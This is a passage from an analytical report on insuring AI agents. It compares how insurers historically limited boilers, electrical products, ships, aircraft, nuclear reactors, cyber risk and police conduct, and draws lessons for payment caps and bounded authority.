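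Chen's guarantee has a similar weakness because it applies to one budget at a time. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 95% chance of staying within a $10,000 budget. If their agents fail independently, about 50 firms will exceed their budgets. If all the agents use the same model, there could be a 5% chance that all 1,000 firms exceed them at once, and the guarantee would still be true for every firm. An insurer using either method would also need to cap the total cover it sells for agents that depend on the same model.

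## How have insurers limited other hazardous activities?

Insurers began limiting dangerous activities long before anyone could calculate what a limit was worth. Boiler insurers charged more for higher steam pressure, ship insurers kept vessels out of icy waters, and aviation insurers helped decide who could fly. How well these limits worked depended largely on whether owners needed the insurance and what happened to those who went without it.

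### Boilers

A steam boiler becomes more dangerous as its pressure rises, so it has a safety valve that releases steam above a set pressure. In nineteenth-century Britain, people sometimes put bricks on the valve to get more work from the boiler. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, though the earlier figure probably misses many deaths.

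In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users around Manchester formed an association to inspect their boilers, partly to remove any excuse for government inspection. Its inspectors only gave advice, and it paid nothing if a boiler they had inspected exploded. Its committee refused to sell insurance because cover would "induce a carelessness", an early complaint about moral hazard. But many boiler owners wanted insurance, and in 1859 rival companies began selling it together with inspections. Their competition forced the association to start guaranteeing the boilers it inspected in 1864.

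Boiler insurers had little power over careless owners. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the company could not condemn a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. Some of the boilers it refused to insure kept running, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for a full examination, so the company had to end the policy or accept an external inspection.

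Other owners bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, just to get a cheap inspection. With so little money at stake, the insurer sometimes didn't bother to inspect. An AI insurer that sells small policies could have an equally weak reason to test its customers' agents.

In 1870, independent inspectors examined fewer than one in five British boilers. Witnesses thought the firms that paid for inspection were mostly the careful ones, so the most dangerous boilers were probably among those not inspected. One boiler maker said that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Injured workers rarely won compensation, so the law gave the other firms little reason to pay for inspection.

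Deaths from boiler explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year between 1881 and 1885, even as the number of boilers grew. Inspection may have helped, but manufacturers had also switched to stronger steel, and an 1880 law made employers liable for more injuries. Bartrip concludes that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions" because it was voluntary. He adds that inspected boilers had good safety records, which could be because careful owners were more likely to sign up.

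The insurers also opposed government inspection. After board members of one boiler insurer lobbied Parliament in 1869, a bill to require inspections failed without a debate. The law Parliament passed in 1882 provided only for investigations after an explosion.

#### Hartford Steam Boiler

American insurers began in much the same way but eventually worked more closely with government. Factory owners used to assume their boilers would explode and kill a worker or two, according to Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Hartford began selling inspection and insurance together in 1866.

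Hartford also charged more to insure boilers with a higher permitted pressure. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around 1916, Fitch gives the example of a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of insurance. At 80 pounds per square inch, the plant paid 1% a year, or $40. The rate rose with the permitted pressure, up to 1.5%, or $60. Hartford's founders had only a little English experience to draw on and probably set these rates mostly by judgement. Pressure remained an important factor in the price until the early 1880s.

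Boiler insurers spent about half of the premium on inspections. In 1915 the inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 as dangerous. These included 1,489 overloaded safety valves. An overloaded valve is comparable to a payment cap that someone has raised without telling the insurer. Fitch argues that inspections reduced losses and that an insurer which skimped on them risked a large increase in claims. However, he wrote from the industry's point of view, and the number of defects doesn't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented.

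Boiler explosions remained common for decades after Hartford opened. Hartford recorded 170 in the United States in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives 159 for the same year. It also reports more than 2,000 explosions over the society's first decade, when the country had at most about 100,000 boilers. On those figures, at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year on average.

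#### From insurers' rules to law

Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* reports that Hartford also wrote construction standards, which the boiler manufacturers' association adopted in 1889. Binding rules came later, after a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. The state then endorsed a short set of rules, one of which limited cast-iron boilers to a pressure of 25 pounds per square inch.

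The engineers' society followed with a national code dated 1914. The committee behind it included an insurance engineer alongside boiler makers, professors and a steel producer. Some manufacturers opposed the limits on pressure, and one accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

Even with a national code, states could demand their own approvals. A campaigner for uniform laws recalled a boiler with 22 stamps. In 1919 state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to agree on "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Many states let insurers' inspectors carry out the inspections that the law requires. The legal requirement solved the main problem of the British system, in which an owner could avoid inspection by going without insurance.

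It is still hard to say how many lives the insurers saved, because boilers could become much safer without insurers setting the limits. Railway locomotives were mostly uninsured, yet Fitch reports fewer explosions after federal rules covered their boilers. On steamboats, explosions per million person-miles fell by 93% between 1825 and 1851, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Langlois and colleagues credit this decline mainly to better machinery and practice, and a second sharp drop to the federal safety law of 1852.

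### Electricity

Fire insurers took a different approach to electricity by testing products before people bought them. In 1893 an engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

Trout and colleagues say that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* describes Merrill as the founder and mentions only "modest support" from two regional fire insurance organisations. Either way, insurers gained a source of technical advice that no company had to pay for alone.

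UL limited what manufacturers could sell with its mark, not how householders could use the product. No law required the mark. But another insurer-created body, the National Fire Protection Association, drafted model codes that governments turned into law. The American electrical code now requires certain products to be certified by approved testing organisations, including UL.

One example is a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL issued a standard for these breakers in 1996, and the electrical code began to require them in 1999. Government engineers estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%.

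Trout and colleagues use these figures to argue that insurers' standards save lives. The fall is encouraging but weak evidence of this device's effect, because the code mostly applied to new wiring and many older homes never got one. Other electrical equipment also improved over those 23 years. But the number of homes grew, so fires per home probably fell by more than 27%.

Insurers also judge fire risk without inspecting every building. The Insurance Services Office, which wrote the generative AI exclusions, scores each community's firefighting on a scale up to 105.5. A second system uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Property insurers use these grades in their own assessments. An AI insurer could similarly test a widely used agent platform once and apply the result to thousands of customers, although it would still need to know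 what each customer allowed its agent to do.

### Shipping

Ship insurance comes closer to bounded authority, because the policy limits where a ship may go. Standard London terms for hull insurance, which covers the ship itself, list waters that a ship may not enter without the insurer's agreement. These waters include most of the Arctic north of 70 degrees and, in winter, the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia between Sweden and Finland. The insurer may charge an extra premium for agreeing.

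These navigating limits work much like the furniture maker's approval rule. The ship can sail freely on ordinary routes, but someone else has to agree before it takes an unusual risk. The insurer approves these voyages itself, whereas an employee approves the furniture maker's payments. Insurer approval is practical for a few unusual voyages a year, but it would be far too slow for hundreds of invoices.

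War cover for ships uses a similar system. Underwriters in London publish a list of dangerous areas, which can change quickly, and a shipowner normally has to notify its insurer before a ship enters one. The insurer can then charge more for that voyage. The furniture maker's schedule already requires similar notice of changes, and its insurer could charge more for a new power, such as access to a second bank account.

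Insurers used to check a ship's logbook and port records to learn where it had been. Most large ships now broadcast their position, so an insurer can follow a voyage as it happens. A crew can switch off or falsify the signal, however, so port records remain useful.

#### Classification societies

A hull insurer also needs to know whether the ship is sound. It usually relies on a classification society, an organisation that surveys ships and writes technical rules for them. The oldest, Lloyd's Register, grew out of a group of underwriters and merchants who met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London and began collecting information about ships in 1760.

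Hull policies normally require the owner to keep the ship "in class" with a classification society the insurer accepts. Under common terms, cover ends automatically if the ship loses its class, although a ship at sea may stay covered until it reaches its next port. Similarly, if an agent's safety certificate lapsed, an AI policy could keep the firm covered until it had safely finished its current payments.

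Shipowners choose and pay the classification society that inspects their ships, so a society that fails too many ships could lose business to a more lenient one. Insurers can reduce this problem by accepting only societies they trust. The same problem would arise if AI developers could shop around for an auditor.

#### Mutual clubs and oil spills

Shipowners insure most of their liability to others through protection and indemnity clubs, which they own. Twelve leading clubs insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share their largest claims. If claims are unexpectedly high, a club can ask its members for more money, so careful owners have a reason to want careless ones to improve or leave. The clubs' rules generally require members to keep their ships up to a classification society's standards and to comply with the safety laws of the country where each ship is registered.

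Governments made insurance for oil spills compulsory. Under an international convention first agreed in 1969, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have a certificate proving it has insurance or another financial guarantee. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. Under its own system, the United States generally requires a certificate of financial responsibility from ships over 300 gross tons that use its waters, whether or not they carry oil as cargo.

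These certificates are easy to enforce because officials can check them in port and turn away or detain a ship without one. But a certificate only proves that money is available if something goes wrong, not that the captain is competent.

Large and medium-sized oil spills from tankers have fallen by more than 90% since the 1970s. Insurers, classification societies and mutual clubs probably helped. But governments also required double hulls, inspected foreign ships in port and improved traffic routing, so the fall is not good evidence of what insurance alone achieved.

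### Aviation

Aviation policies often limit who may fly, for what purpose and where. A small company's policy might cover its aircraft only when a commercial pilot with at least 500 flight hours, including 25 in the same model, flies it on company business within the United States and Canada. If the company lends the aircraft to a pilot with only 200 hours, or starts selling sightseeing trips, the insurer can often refuse a claim. Some policies still cover the flight if an emergency forces the pilot outside the permitted territory.

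Apart from the missing limit on amounts, this closely resembles a schedule of authority for an AI agent:

| Dimension | Aviation policy | AI agent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Named pilots, or any pilot with a minimum number of hours | A named model and version that has passed set tests |
| Kind of action | Company business, but not paid flights for the public | Paying invoices, but not trading currencies |
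| Object or place | Flights within listed countries | Payments to listed suppliers |
| Approval | The insurer agrees before a new pilot flies | The insurer agrees before the firm changes the agent's permissions |

The comparison between pilots and AI agents is weakest for experience. A pilot's 500 flight hours still count next year, but an insurer may learn much less from an AI agent's record after the developer updates the model.

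Insurers usually discover a breach of these terms only after a crash, when they examine the pilot's licence and logbook. If the pilot's inexperience did not contribute to the crash, the policy wording and local law determine whether the insurer can refuse the claim, as they do when the furniture maker switches off its approval rule.

Airlines generally need liability insurance by law, and banks and leasing companies demand cover for the aircraft they finance. A private owner without a loan may not have to buy insurance. Governments also license pilots and approve aircraft designs, and they can ground an aircraft even if its owner has no insurance. An insurer's 500-hour minimum is stricter than the licence and may make flying safer, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the rules every pilot already has to follow.

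### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had fewer customers than the insurers of these other industries and faced much larger possible losses. Trout recounts that electricity companies were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and private insurers could not cover the worst accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required insurance, limited the industry's liability and offered the prospect of government help with larger losses.

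The Act channels liability to the reactor's operator. If a faulty pump causes an accident, the victims don't have to work out whether the pump maker, the designer or the operator should pay, because the operator's insurance covers all three. This simplifies claims and avoids the need for separate insurance for the same accident. But the pump maker has less reason to be careful unless the operator insists on it.

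The money comes in layers. The figures below are from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updated in July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per reactor site |
| Secondary cover | Reactor owners, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
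| Surcharge | Reactor owners, if claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first three layers come to more than $16 billion. The second layer is effectively self-insurance by the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), because the owners share the excess equally across all 95 reactors in the system. If an accident caused $2.4 billion of harm, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay $20 million for each reactor, regardless of which one had the accident.

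Other countries rely more on governments. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, has three layers: at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from a group of governments. These add up to at least €1.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the American total.

The system has paid claims after a serious accident. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million then available from the first layer. This shows that the insurers could respond quickly to an accident with modest claims, but it did not test the later layers.

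#### What the insurers do and what the regulator does

American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, is the only pool that writes nuclear liability insurance in the United States. Its average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* explains that the $500 million limit applies to a site's whole lifetime, so a large claim leaves less cover for any later accident.

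The pool inspects sites and can charge more for those it considers worse. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which usually keeps its findings private. This is good evidence that the inspectors can recognise a poorly run plant, but much weaker evidence that their surcharges make plants safer, because the regulator and INPO were pushing the same plants to improve.

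The industry set up INPO after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and compare their performance. INPO works alongside Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the electricity companies own. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each reactor site to stabilise and clean up the plant after an accident, and only NEIL now provides it. NEIL has required its members to belong to INPO and has considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. A badly run plant can therefore face higher premiums, as well as criticism from companies that would have to help pay for an accident.

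The regulator still sets the most important limits. A reactor's licence specifies its maximum power and the safety equipment that must work while it runs, and the regulator can order it to shut down. Insurers can raise premiums, add conditions or withdraw cover, but the regulator has already set minimum safety standards. Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of insurers controlling a dangerous technology by themselves.

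### How do these industries compare with AI agents?

The table compares the industries on five things that affect whether an insurer can limit a risk. The boiler entries describe the United States around 1900.

| Activity | Policyholders | Technical change | Ease of inspection | Maximum loss | Need to insure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Thousands of factories | Slow | Easy, but the owner must stop the boiler | A factory and its neighbours | Voluntary, though states later required inspection |
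| Electrical products | Millions of property owners, but far fewer manufacturers | Moderate | Easy before sale | Usually a building, sometimes many | Mostly from lenders, with product rules in building codes |
| Shipping | Thousands of owners | Slow | Fairly easy in port | Billions of dollars for a bad oil spill | Lenders, and governments for oil spills |
| Aviation | Airlines and many private owners | Slow | Easy for aircraft and licences, harder for a pilot's judgement | Billions of dollars | Law for airlines, and lenders |
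| Nuclear power | Owners of 95 reactors in the American system | Very slow | Easy, with few sites | Possibly far more than $16 billion | Law |
| AI agents | Potentially millions of firms | New models every few months | Easy for a payment cap, hard for the model itself | The cap for some agents, many billions for others | Little beyond what customers or lenders demand |

AI systems most resemble other insured hazards in that an insurer can limit something simple, such as a boiler's pressure, a ship's position or a payment agent's spending, without fully understanding what makes the activity dangerous. Hartford did not need to predict exactly when a boiler would explode to know that higher pressure was more dangerous.

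Classification societies and boiler inspectors gave insurers information that did not depend on the owner's word. A bank can do the same by confirming an AI system's payment cap. The bank's check is cheaper because nobody has to stop a factory or wait for a ship to reach port.

Testing the agent itself could cost much more. If the wholesaler's insurer spent half of the premium on inspection, as Hartford did, it would have to charge about $12,000 instead of $5,300 to cover the same expected losses and profit margin. The tests might still be worthwhile if they prevented enough mistakes, but many small firms would probably prefer a cheaper insurer that did no testing.

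A bigger difference is that AI is changing much faster than boilers did. A typical boiler for driving machinery ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, so inspectors had 40 years to get used to the increase. The national boiler code came nearly half a century after Hartford's first policies. An AI standard that took even two years to write could describe agents that hardly anyone still used.

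A boiler explosion in one city does not normally cause another elsewhere. A defective electrical product is a better comparison for a faulty AI model, because the same flaw can be in thousands of buildings. But UL can test a product's design before sale, and the product then stays mostly the same, whereas an AI developer can change a model after thousands of firms have started using it. Criminals can also look for ways around an agent's limits, which makes cyber insurance a closer comparison in this respect than boiler or ship insurance.

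Nuclear power is a poor comparison for a furniture maker's payment agent but a better one for a company building the most powerful models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the "most direct parallel" to advanced AI among the industries it examines, mainly because an accident could cost far more than ordinary insurance would pay. It acknowledges that the likely causes and probability of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers could disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Harm from a model might spread through many firms before anyone identifies the cause, whereas a reactor accident happens at a known site with a known operator.

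The largest difference for now is whether insurance is required. A reactor owner without cover can't legally run the reactor, and an oil tanker without a certificate can't enter most major ports. A firm that loses its AI insurance can usually keep its agent running with the same permissions, just as British factory owners kept running boilers their insurers had refused to cover.

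## Do insurers enforce safety requirements in practice?

An insurer can ask for a payment cap, write it into the policy and check it with the bank. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether insurers go to this much effort in practice.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers are often better than governments at collecting information on which precautions work, who takes them and what accidents cost. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they write that regulators "are not paid for performance", whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Once it has sold a policy, an insurer also profits from safety, because it keeps the premium and pays fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

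Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers seldom regulate safety well. Their examples, as Trout summarises them, include insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and insurers that helped customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. They also object to counting a deductible as an insurer's safety measure, since it is the part of the loss that the insurer doesn't cover.

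Both sides agree that insurance sometimes makes people safer, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses. The two sides mainly disagree about how often insurance improves safety.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout proposes a test. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates.

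Suppose the furniture maker's agent would cause average losses of $20,000 a year without insurance. Once insured, the firm stops checking the bank's log every week, and the average rises to $26,000. If the insurer requires the weekly checks and a lower payment cap, the average might fall to $15,000, so insurance would prevent $5,000 of harm a year. If the insurer only sends a questionnaire, the average stays at $26,000, and insurance adds $6,000 of harm a year.

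Trout adds that an insurer can improve on a firm's own decisions only if the firm was already taking too little care, perhaps because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes or because it is racing a competitor. If the firm took every precaution worth the cost, the most an insurer could usefully do is offset the moral hazard created by its own coverage.

He then asks when insurers make a serious effort. These are the conditions he finds favourable and unfavourable:

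| | Insurer probably does more | Insurer probably does less |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholders | A few large companies | Many consumers or small firms |
| Risk | Rare disasters, with a high policy limit | Small, frequent losses |
| Law | Clear and strict liability | Rules that leave lawyers plenty to argue about |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual that its policyholders own | A general insurer |
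| Market | One insurer or a few | Many insurers competing on price |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Studies of pollution insurance support the second row. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced spills and leaks. In car insurance, one study found strong evidence of moral hazard, and another found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

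Trout also notes that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, whose members have the same reason as shipowners in a mutual club to put pressure on careless members. But firms that set up a mutual may already have been unusually serious about safety, which would make mutuals look more effective than they are.

### Cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts for those precautions, and update their requirements every year.

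The market grew, but the discounts mostly did not appear. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examines 235 sets of insurers' filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. These filings give unusually direct evidence of how insurers set prices, because American states require many insurers to file their policies, application forms and pricing formulas. According to the researchers' summary, *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected losses. Others adjusted the rate for a firm's revenue or assets and its industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers also used information about the firm's security.

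The filings are good evidence of what the formulas contained but weaker evidence of what underwriters did, because an underwriter could still turn down a firm with poor security. They also leave out the prices of policies sold in the less regulated "surplus lines" market, which some experts think was a large part of the total.

Insurers' security questionnaires often had dozens of questions. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that a firm could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have forgotten to enable it on some old accounts. A technical inspection might have found those accounts. They write that many insurers avoided inspections because brokers and clients wanted a quick, unobtrusive process and could take their business elsewhere.

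#### After the ransomware losses

After an unexpected surge in ransomware claims that began in 2019, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. The dispute resolution company JAMS (2022) reported that premiums rose by 92% in 2021 alone.

Insurers also became stricter. Trout reports that they now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers.

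Higher prices and stricter terms did not drive buyers away. JAMS cites figures showing that the share of firms and individuals buying cyber insurance rose from 47% in 2019 to 61% in 2022, although other estimates for 2022 are lower. Insurers could probably demand more because their rivals had suffered the same losses, so a firm that disliked one insurer's terms would find similar terms elsewhere.

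Price increases later slowed, and the rating agency AM Best titled its 2024 report on the American market "Hot Pricing Cools Off, Rapid Growth Stalls". The main requirements seem to have survived, since Trout still described them as a consensus in January 2026. It is less clear that insurers were checking them properly, because an insurer can keep a requirement on its application form without verifying the answers. In October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff wrote that many insurers still relied on questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients.

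#### Did the requirements make firms safer?

In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), Talesh draws on interviews, observation and document analysis to conclude that cyber insurers are "symbolic regulators". He argues that they offer services that look reassuring but do little to improve security, and that government agencies then copy the insurers' practices without evidence that they work.

Talesh's methods are well suited to showing how insurers and their customers behave, but not how insurance affected the number of breaches at insured firms. He also cites a January 2021 finding by the American cybersecurity agency that victims of recent attacks on cloud services had neglected basic precautions, including multi-factor authentication. That finding covers firms with and without insurance, and it came too early to test most of the stricter requirements.

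It is also hard to say how much credit insurers deserve for the spread of multi-factor authentication. Software companies and governments were promoting it at the same time, and ransomware attacks gave firms a good reason to adopt it.

#### Lawyers instead of safeguards

A liability insurer can reduce its claims by making accidents rarer or by making them harder to prove in court, and cyber insurers have sometimes done the latter. They often supply the lawyers who oversee breach investigations, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the record in court. The insurer then loses the data it needs to learn which safeguards work.

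Trout is much more hopeful about insurance, but he agrees that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the firm that suffered the breach.

AI agents could produce the same conflict. An insurer might ask for complete records of an agent's actions when it sells the policy, then regret asking if a victim later uses those records to prove that the firm had switched off the agent's payment cap.

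#### How much of this applies to AI agents?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do even worse with AI, because most companies can keep AI failures secret, few insurers have the expertise to test a model, and researchers disagree about which safeguards work best. They make an exception for risks that produce visible and frequent accidents, such as crashes by self-driving cars, but they count agents that transfer funds incorrectly among the difficult risks.

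Cyber insurers struggled to enforce security requirements partly because a company's security depends on thousands of settings across many computers. Insurers would probably find limits on payment agents easier to enforce, because a payment cap is one setting and the bank can confirm it. The problems cyber insurers had are much more likely to recur with an agent that has broad access to a company's computer systems, because an insurer would have to assess many permissions and how they interact.

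Access controls are an obvious place for insurers to start. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. This doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, since companies without a breach may have lacked them too. But insurers can easily identify a firm without any access controls, even with a questionnaire.

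### Police insurance

Police insurance is a better example of an insurer limiting what someone may do. Many American towns buy insurance against claims of police misconduct, often from a pool they own with other towns. The legal scholar John Rappaport studied these insurers in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police*, mainly through interviews and the insurers' documents. He found insurers that supplied model rules on the use of force, paid for training, inspected police departments and urged towns to deal with officers who attracted repeated claims. Trout counts his study among the success stories.

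The police department in St. Ann, a small city in Missouri, was known for high-speed chases. Over two years, 19 of these chases ended in crashes, injuring 11 people, the Washington Post reported in 2022. After another chase left a driver permanently disabled, the city's insurance pool threatened to cancel its coverage unless the police restricted chases. The city looked for another insurer and found that its costs would nearly double. In 2019 the department banned high-speed chases over traffic violations and minor, nonviolent crimes.

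The new rule resembled bounded authority. Officers could still chase a violent suspect, but they could no longer chase a driver over an expired licence plate. But unlike a bank's payment cap, the rule depended on officers obeying it.

Maywood, a small city in California, disbanded its police department in 2010 after its insurer withdrew cover, and the county sheriff took over. A small city can't easily risk a judgment of several million dollars, so its insurer has far more power over it than an insurer has over a customer that can operate without a policy.

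These cases are good evidence that insurers can change police rules, but weaker evidence that insurers reduce injuries across the country. People who work in insurance have a reason to describe their efforts as successful. Lawsuits and journalists were also pressuring St. Ann at the same time. And insurers tend to intervene after a few unusually bad years, when claims would probably fall somewhat anyway. A stronger study would compare similar towns whose insurers did and did not intervene.

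Insurers also have little influence over the largest police departments, because big cities such as New York usually pay claims from their own funds.

### Anaesthesia and shared claims data

Insurers helped doctors differently, by sharing information. In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums, and their professional society began the Closed Claims Project. Anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed claims and recorded on a standard form what had gone wrong. A single hospital might have only one serious accident in several years, but anaesthetists could see patterns in the combined files.

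Many of the worst injuries happened because patients did not get enough oxygen. Sometimes the anaesthetist had misplaced the breathing tube and noticed too late. The reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented many of these injuries. The profession adopted monitoring standards in 1986 and later added pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood.

Trout and colleagues write that the project led to practices that "helped drive a sharp reduction in fatalities" and made insurance easier to get. Anaesthesia did become much safer, but it is hard to tell how much the project contributed, because drugs, equipment and training improved over the same period and Harvard's hospitals had already written their own monitoring rules.

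Some of the best evidence for caution comes from the project itself. Frederick Cheney and colleagues reported in 2006 that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen steadily since 1975, and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of pulse oximeters and carbon dioxide monitors. A randomised trial of 20,802 patients, published in 1993, found that pulse oximeters made no significant difference to the overall rate of complications, though the trial was too small to rule out an effect on very rare deaths.

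Claims files also leave out the operations that went well, so researchers can use the accidents they record to identify possible causes of death, but not to calculate how often patients die.

The project is therefore better evidence that sharing claims can reveal the causes of accidents than that any particular rule saved lives. AI insurers could also benefit from sharing claims. If ten insurers each see two cases of an agent paying a forged invoice, each has little to learn from alone, but together they have 20 cases. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of AI incidents for this reason, although its contents would go out of date quickly.

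### Why might an insurer not insist?

An insurer that knows which safeguards work may still not require them, partly because it competes with other insurers. Suppose the furniture maker's insurer spends $3,000 helping the firm set up controls that reduce claims by $2,000 a year. The insurer needs to keep the customer for 18 months to recover its money. But the policy lasts only a year, after which a rival that spent nothing on the controls can offer the safer firm a lower price. Abraham and Schwarcz consider this a major reason competing insurers invest too little in safety.

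A rival insurer can also attract customers by setting looser safety requirements. The furniture maker may prefer an insurer that lets it skip human approval, especially if the broker says the cover is otherwise the same. The St. Ann insurance pool was in a stronger position because the alternatives were so expensive.

Many insurers are avoiding the question of safety requirements by excluding AI from coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. CSIS describes these exclusions as regulating "by withdrawal".

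Another reason is the cost of inspection. Suppose an inspection would prevent one-fifth of expected claims. On a policy with $5,000 of expected claims a year, the insurer would save $1,000, so it shouldn't spend more than that on the inspection. If expected claims were $500,000, it could spend up to $100,000. Romanosky and colleagues put the average cyber premium at between $10,000 and $25,000, which leaves little money to test each customer's systems thoroughly. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

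The largest companies can also insure themselves. Many own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive can collect claims data and charge a careless division more, but it can hardly refuse to cover a product its parent is determined to launch. Google and Microsoft both have captives, and Trout expects large AI developers would use them to avoid an outside insurer's demands.

### What happens above the policy limit?

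An insurer also has less reason to prevent a loss that is much larger than the policy limit. Suppose a company has $50 million of cover and a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. The average harm is $50 million a year, but the insurer's average cost is only $500,000 because it pays at most $50 million if the loss occurs.

The next table compares three safeguards, ignoring the deductible:

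| Safeguard | Average harm prevented each year | Insurer's average saving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the loss | $25 million | $250,000 |
| Reduces the loss from $5 billion to $500 million | $45 million | Nothing |
| Reduces the loss from $5 billion to $20 million | $49.8 million | $300,000 |

The second safeguard would prevent 90% of the harm but save the insurer nothing, because a $500 million loss would still use up the whole policy. If the safeguard cost $1 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it, even though it would be well worth the price to the public.

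The third safeguard helps the insurer because it brings the largest possible loss below the policy limit. Bounded authority appeals most to insurers when it does this. The furniture maker's agent can lose at most $700,000, so an insurer that provides $1 million of cover has a reason to care about every dollar above the deductible.

An insurer may still prefer safeguards against losses far above its policy limit, because a disaster could bankrupt a valuable customer or damage the insurer's reputation. These motives are real, but they are much less reliable than the prospect of paying a smaller claim.

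### Which firms would insurers influence?

#### Small deployers

The wholesaler and the furniture maker pay too little in premiums for an insurer to test their agents individually. By Trout's conditions, insurers are unlikely to watch them closely, because they are small firms with mostly small losses. But they are less able than a large company to refuse a standard requirement, and a policy can cover nearly all the losses their agents could cause.

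The record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers will settle on a few simple requirements, such as a payment cap and separate credentials for the agent. They may wait until many of them have lost money, as they did with ransomware. Automatic checks through a bank or software platform would help, because a check that costs $5 is worth making even on a very small policy.

Small firms in the same industry could also form a pool, as the towns did. Each member would then have a reason to want the others to cap their agents' payments.

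#### Large deployers

A large retailer might run hundreds of AI agents and pay enough in premiums to make a detailed inspection worthwhile for the insurer. The retailer may want the inspection, since large companies often buy insurance partly for the advice that comes with it. But it can also pay many ordinary losses itself, so it can resist requirements that would slow its business.

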